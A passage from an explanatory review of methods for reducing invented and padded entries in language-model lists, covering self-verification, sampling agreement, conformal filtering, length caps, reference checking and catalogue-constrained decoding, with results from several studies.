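| 6 | 60% | 87% | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 98% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the checker removes more true entries than false ones. If those nine films are the whole true set, F1 falls slightly, from 0.947 to 0.936. A filter also can't add a missing member. Real checkers are also most likely to let through the false entries that most resemble true members.

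### Questioning each entry

The model itself can act as the checker. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had models work in four steps:

1. The model drafts a list.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final list that takes the answers into account.

In one example, a model's draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", the model answers Chicago, so it leaves her out of the final list.

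The researchers tried three versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. In the separate version, it answers each question in its own prompt. They tested these with Llama 65B on 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" and took the correct answers from the database Wikidata.

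| Method | Precision | True entries per list | False entries per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Separate | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Asking separate questions removed about 73% of the false entries and 36% of the true ones. The tradeoff was better on 55 questions made from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. On these questions, false entries fell from 4.05 to 1.52 per list, while true ones fell only from 0.55 to 0.52, and precision rose from 12% to 22%.

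The lists were still very poor. Wikidata had around 600 right answers to a typical question, but the final lists averaged only 0.38 true entries, which means at least 62% of them contained none. Llama 65B is long outdated, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

The comparison between versions is more useful. Hiding the draft from the model helped, which fits the later finding that models too often judge their own answers correct. Open questions worked slightly better than yes-or-no ones (22% precision against 19% on the category lists), but with only 55 questions that gap could be due to chance. The researchers also saw that ChatGPT tended to agree with the fact in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was right.

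Open questions should work best for catching real items that don't belong on the list. If a list of films directed by Jacques Tati includes *Soigne ton gauche*, a model asked who directed it may well know that it was René Clément. The same question would probably not expose an invented title with "Hulot" in it, because the name suggests Tati.

Checking ten entries separately, with one question each, takes 13 calls to the model instead of one, although the model can answer the ten questions in parallel. Telling Llama 2 70B Chat to think step by step takes less computation, but it raised the number of false entries per list on the Wikidata questions from 3.93 to 8.92, and the number of true ones only from 0.55 to 0.75.

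### Keeping the entries that recur

Another check is to ask the model for the same list many times and count how often each entry appears. Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, sampled 50 lists for each question and grouped entries with nearly the same spelling. They dropped groups below a minimum size, which they had tuned on other questions, and made a new list from the rest. The new list can therefore combine members that never appeared together in one sample.

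They also tried using agreement only to filter a single list, removing entries that rarely appeared in the other samples. The table shows ChatGPT's results on QAMPARI, a set of list questions based on Wikipedia.

| Method | Entries | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% | 15.4% |
| One list, rare entries removed | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Merged list, frequent entries kept | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% | 19.5% |
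| Merged list, entries checked against retrieved passages | 40.8 | 13.4% | 29.8% | 15.7% |

Filtering by agreement raised precision by less than three points and lowered recall by about a tenth, so F1 barely changed. Merging lists raised recall by almost half and gave slightly better precision than a single list. Agreement was clearly informative, since picking the same number of groups at random gave a precision of only 11.9%. But most of the benefit came from finding more members rather than removing false ones.

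The 50 lists together contained 40.1% of the true members, nearly three times as many as one list. The model can therefore recall many of the members missing from a single list when it tries again. The merged list kept only half of the true members found across the 50 lists, because many of these appeared too rarely to pass the threshold. Lowering the threshold would include more true members, but also more false entries.

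Checking for agreement between samples can't catch an invention that recurs, as some false package names do. Grouping answers by spelling would also count *Monsieur Hulot's Holiday* and *Les Vacances de Monsieur Hulot* as two films, splitting the support for one true member.

The cost is 50 lists in place of one, though Thirukovalluru and colleagues found that the gains levelled off after about 20.

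### Filtering to a chosen error rate

A threshold tuned for F1 comes with no promise about how many false entries will remain. Conformal filtering sets the threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen level. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed it for the separate claims in an answer. For lists, it would work as follows:

1. Collect n lists written in response to the same kind of request, and label every entry true or false.
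2. Score each entry, for example by how often it recurs in other samples.
3. For each list, find the lowest cut-off that leaves no false entry.
4. Sort these n cut-offs from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate to allow.
5. Remove every entry that scores below this cut-off from future lists.

With 19 labelled lists and an α of 10%, the rule picks the 18th lowest cut-off. A new list has a cut-off of its own, which is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. In 18 cases out of 20 it is no higher than the one chosen, and then no false entry gets through. In general:

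P(every remaining entry is true) ≥ 1 − α

A target of 90% means that 90% of lists should contain no false entries. It doesn't mean that 90% of the claims in each answer are right, as *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. The target is demanding for a long list because a single false entry counts as failure, while an empty list counts as a success.

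The guarantee also holds only on average over many requests and possible calibration sets. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 of GPT-4's answers for each task and calibrated on half of them at a time. Accuracy varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so any one system could fall well below its target.

The share of claims that must be removed depends on how much was wrong at the start. On biographies, removing roughly half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised it by about 15 points, and on maths problems, removing a tenth produced a similar gain. Some of the removed claims were false, so these fractions overstate the loss of true ones.

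*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on newer open models that had a reference text in the prompt. At strict targets, the filter often left an empty or uninformative answer. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) found the same tradeoff in agents that search before they answer. With stricter targets, fewer answers contained any claims, but more of those that did were fully supported.

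The guarantee also failed when the new answers differed from the calibration set. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to a different model, accuracy could fall below the target. Accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Calibrating on answers with the same share of planted errors raised accuracy again, but the filter left many more answers empty.

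This matters for padding because requesting a number of items changes the share of false entries. If a developer calibrates a filter on lists written without a requested number and then lets users ask for ten items, the assumption behind the guarantee no longer holds.

Checking claims against a source text need not take much computation. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims as well as or better than large language models, and the researchers estimate that it used about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b. It may also be possible to avoid deleting claims afterwards. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards answers whose claims score well, and reports more useful answers at the same target. The advantage was largest when claims depended on one another, which list entries seldom do.

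### Caps on length

The simplest filter is a limit on the number of entries. If a model writes true members first, cutting the end of the list removes mostly padding, as it would with the 25 planets. Position is often a weaker guide to which entries are true. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut Llama 2 70B Chat's biographies to ten sentences, the share of supported facts rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%. A limit in the prompt can also encourage padding by suggesting a length, as "up to k" did in extraction, so applying the limit in software after the model finishes is safer.

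A cap should work better if the software first ranks the entries by confidence. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested this by having models read long reports about cyberattacks and list the groups responsible, the software vulnerabilities and the attack techniques. The two low-cost models in the main test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, found 81% to 98% of the reference items, but their precision was only 6% to 34%. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per report where the reference had at most two. The larger GPT-6.1 Sol did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 5.7%.

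Hardly any of the extra entries were invented. In a weighted sample labelled by other language models, 1.2% had no support in the text, while 65.6% were real items that the report mentioned only as background. Another 19.9% concerned the attack but were missing from the reference, which covers only the main items, so the precision figures are somewhat too low.

Qian ranked the entries by how often they recurred in five further samples and kept the top 30%. Precision rose by 12 to 23 points, depending on the model and the kind of item. For attackers named by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rose from 32.1% to 50.0%. Correct entries in the shortened list amounted to 15% of the original list, compared with 32.1% before the cut, so the cut kept only about 47% of the correct entries, and half the entries in the shortened list were still wrong.

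Qian concludes that people can use such scores to decide which entries to review first, but not to establish that any entry is true. In 45 test cases, adding one sentence that misattributed an item overturned the model's confident judgement at least 95.6% of the time.

When the extra entries are real but irrelevant, a more specific request may help more than a cap. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) compared a general instruction to extract causal claims with one that included the user's question. The general prompt produced far too many claims. Including the question brought the number close to the expected level in the commercial models, without extra samples.

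### Search and checks on references

Search can supply members that a model doesn't recall, as the Wikipedia page did in *ListQA*, but models still invent entries when they search. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited. They classed an address as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it.

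By that measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of the addresses were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rate and gave 113 addresses per query. OpenAI's deep research agent gave 41 and invented only 3.5%, so a long reference list isn't necessarily unreliable. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may once have existed. An address that loads may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

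The researchers then gave three newer models a tool that tests addresses and let them correct their own references on 435 questions. The last two columns compare how long the reference lists were in this test and in an earlier run, which used more questions of the same kind and no tool.

| Model | Addresses that failed, before | Addresses that failed, after | Addresses per question, no tool | Addresses per question, with tool |
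|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 46.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 28.3 | 18.4 |

The drop in failures is large, but GPT-5.1's lists also shrank by about three quarters. If the tool caused the shrinkage, the lists lost many more working references than broken ones. The two runs differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

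The final failure rates are also slightly too low. For 10% to 20% of the addresses, the tool could not determine whether the page existed, often because the site blocked automated visits. When 600 of these addresses were checked in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's failure rate.

A tool helps little if the model doesn't use its results. GPT-5-nano called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final references failed.

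*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested whether models with search could copy out the details of a real paper. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names of 931 papers and asked for complete references. The models searched almost every time, yet only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Accuracy per field fell from 92.7% for famous papers to 65.0% for recent ones, so search did not make up for what the models didn't already know.

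To correct the references, the researchers used software that fetches a paper's official record from bibliographic databases. In one version, the model could call this software while it searched. In the other, it finished its reference and then revised it against the record.

| Correct fields | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 81.4% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Look-up during the search | 86.7% | 84.0% | not tested |
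| Look-up and revision afterwards | 92.5% | 87.2% | 94.9% |

Revising the references afterwards raised the share that were fully correct to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the model did everything at once.

Two features of the test probably make these results look better than they should. The look-up software also supplied much of the data that the researchers scored against. When the look-up came afterwards, it apparently used the benchmark's own link or DOI for each paper, whereas a model that used the software during its search had to find the identifier itself. Someone correcting a real bibliography has no such link, especially for a paper that doesn't exist.

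Correction fully repaired 57.9% of the references with one or two wrong fields, but only two of the 14 in which the model had described a different paper.

### Restricting a list to a catalogue

If every possible member appears in a catalogue, software can stop a model from writing anything else. The software stores the catalogue as a tree of tokens and, at each step, allows only the tokens that continue at least one entry. For example, if no title in a film database begins with "Monsieur Hulot à", the model can't write *Monsieur Hulot à la gare*.

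This rules out invented members but not padding. Once the software has removed the forbidden tokens, their probability goes to the remaining ones, and the model writes some other real title that doesn't belong on the list, perhaps *Soigne ton gauche*. That error is harder to spot than an invented title, which a search would expose. Looking up finished entries and deleting those missing from the catalogue is safer in this respect, because nothing replaces the deleted entries.

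Restricting a model to entries in a catalogue may achieve little on its own. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes a system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that turns threat reports into simulated attacks. In its output, 94.9% of the steps had an identifier from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. But only 74.0% of the techniques in the output appeared in the source report, and the system covered only 52.5% of the techniques in that report. Forcing every identifier to be valid would have changed about one step in 20 and left most of the wrong techniques in place.

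Retrieving relevant catalogue entries and showing them to the model has a similar limit. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), this helped models find rare techniques but did not stop them from choosing wrong ones.

Checking a list against an incomplete catalogue also removes true members. In the BibTeX test, 11.1% of the models' look-ups found no record. The figure was 18.2% for AI papers, many of which are workshop papers or preprints without a DOI.

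### Agents that must collect everything

Some recent benchmarks ask search agents for complete sets, which tests for omissions as well as padding. Jeong (2026), in *Ko-WideSearch*, gave twenty web agents 228 tasks in Korean, such as listing every member of a league or a dynasty and several facts about each. The agents were good at finding the members. In one example, the F1 for the names was 92.8%, so precision and recall were both about 87% or higher. When an entry counted only if all its facts were right, F1 fell to 53.7%. More searching and spending did not close the gap.

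These sets are well defined and easy to look up, whereas omissions were common on the broader questions in *DeepSearchQA*. *Table-as-Search* (2026) reports that nobody can feasibly compile the full answer for some business searches, such as finding every company that meets several conditions. Its evaluators use an expert-checked reference list and a list of known wrong answers, so they can't measure true recall.

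Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that omissions will become a more serious problem than hallucinations in medical tools that search patients' records. A doctor can check a diagnosis the tool lists by following a link, but can't check for missed diagnoses this way. All eight clinicians in an ongoing interview study raised concerns about hallucinations, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked. The researchers know of no large study that measures the harm when such tools miss a note or a diagnosis, partly because finding omissions requires someone to read the full records.

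People who evaluate search engines get around this by pooling. They run several different systems, judge the top results from all of them, and treat the relevant ones as the true set. The pool leaves out any member that every system missed, so the estimate of recall is an upper limit.
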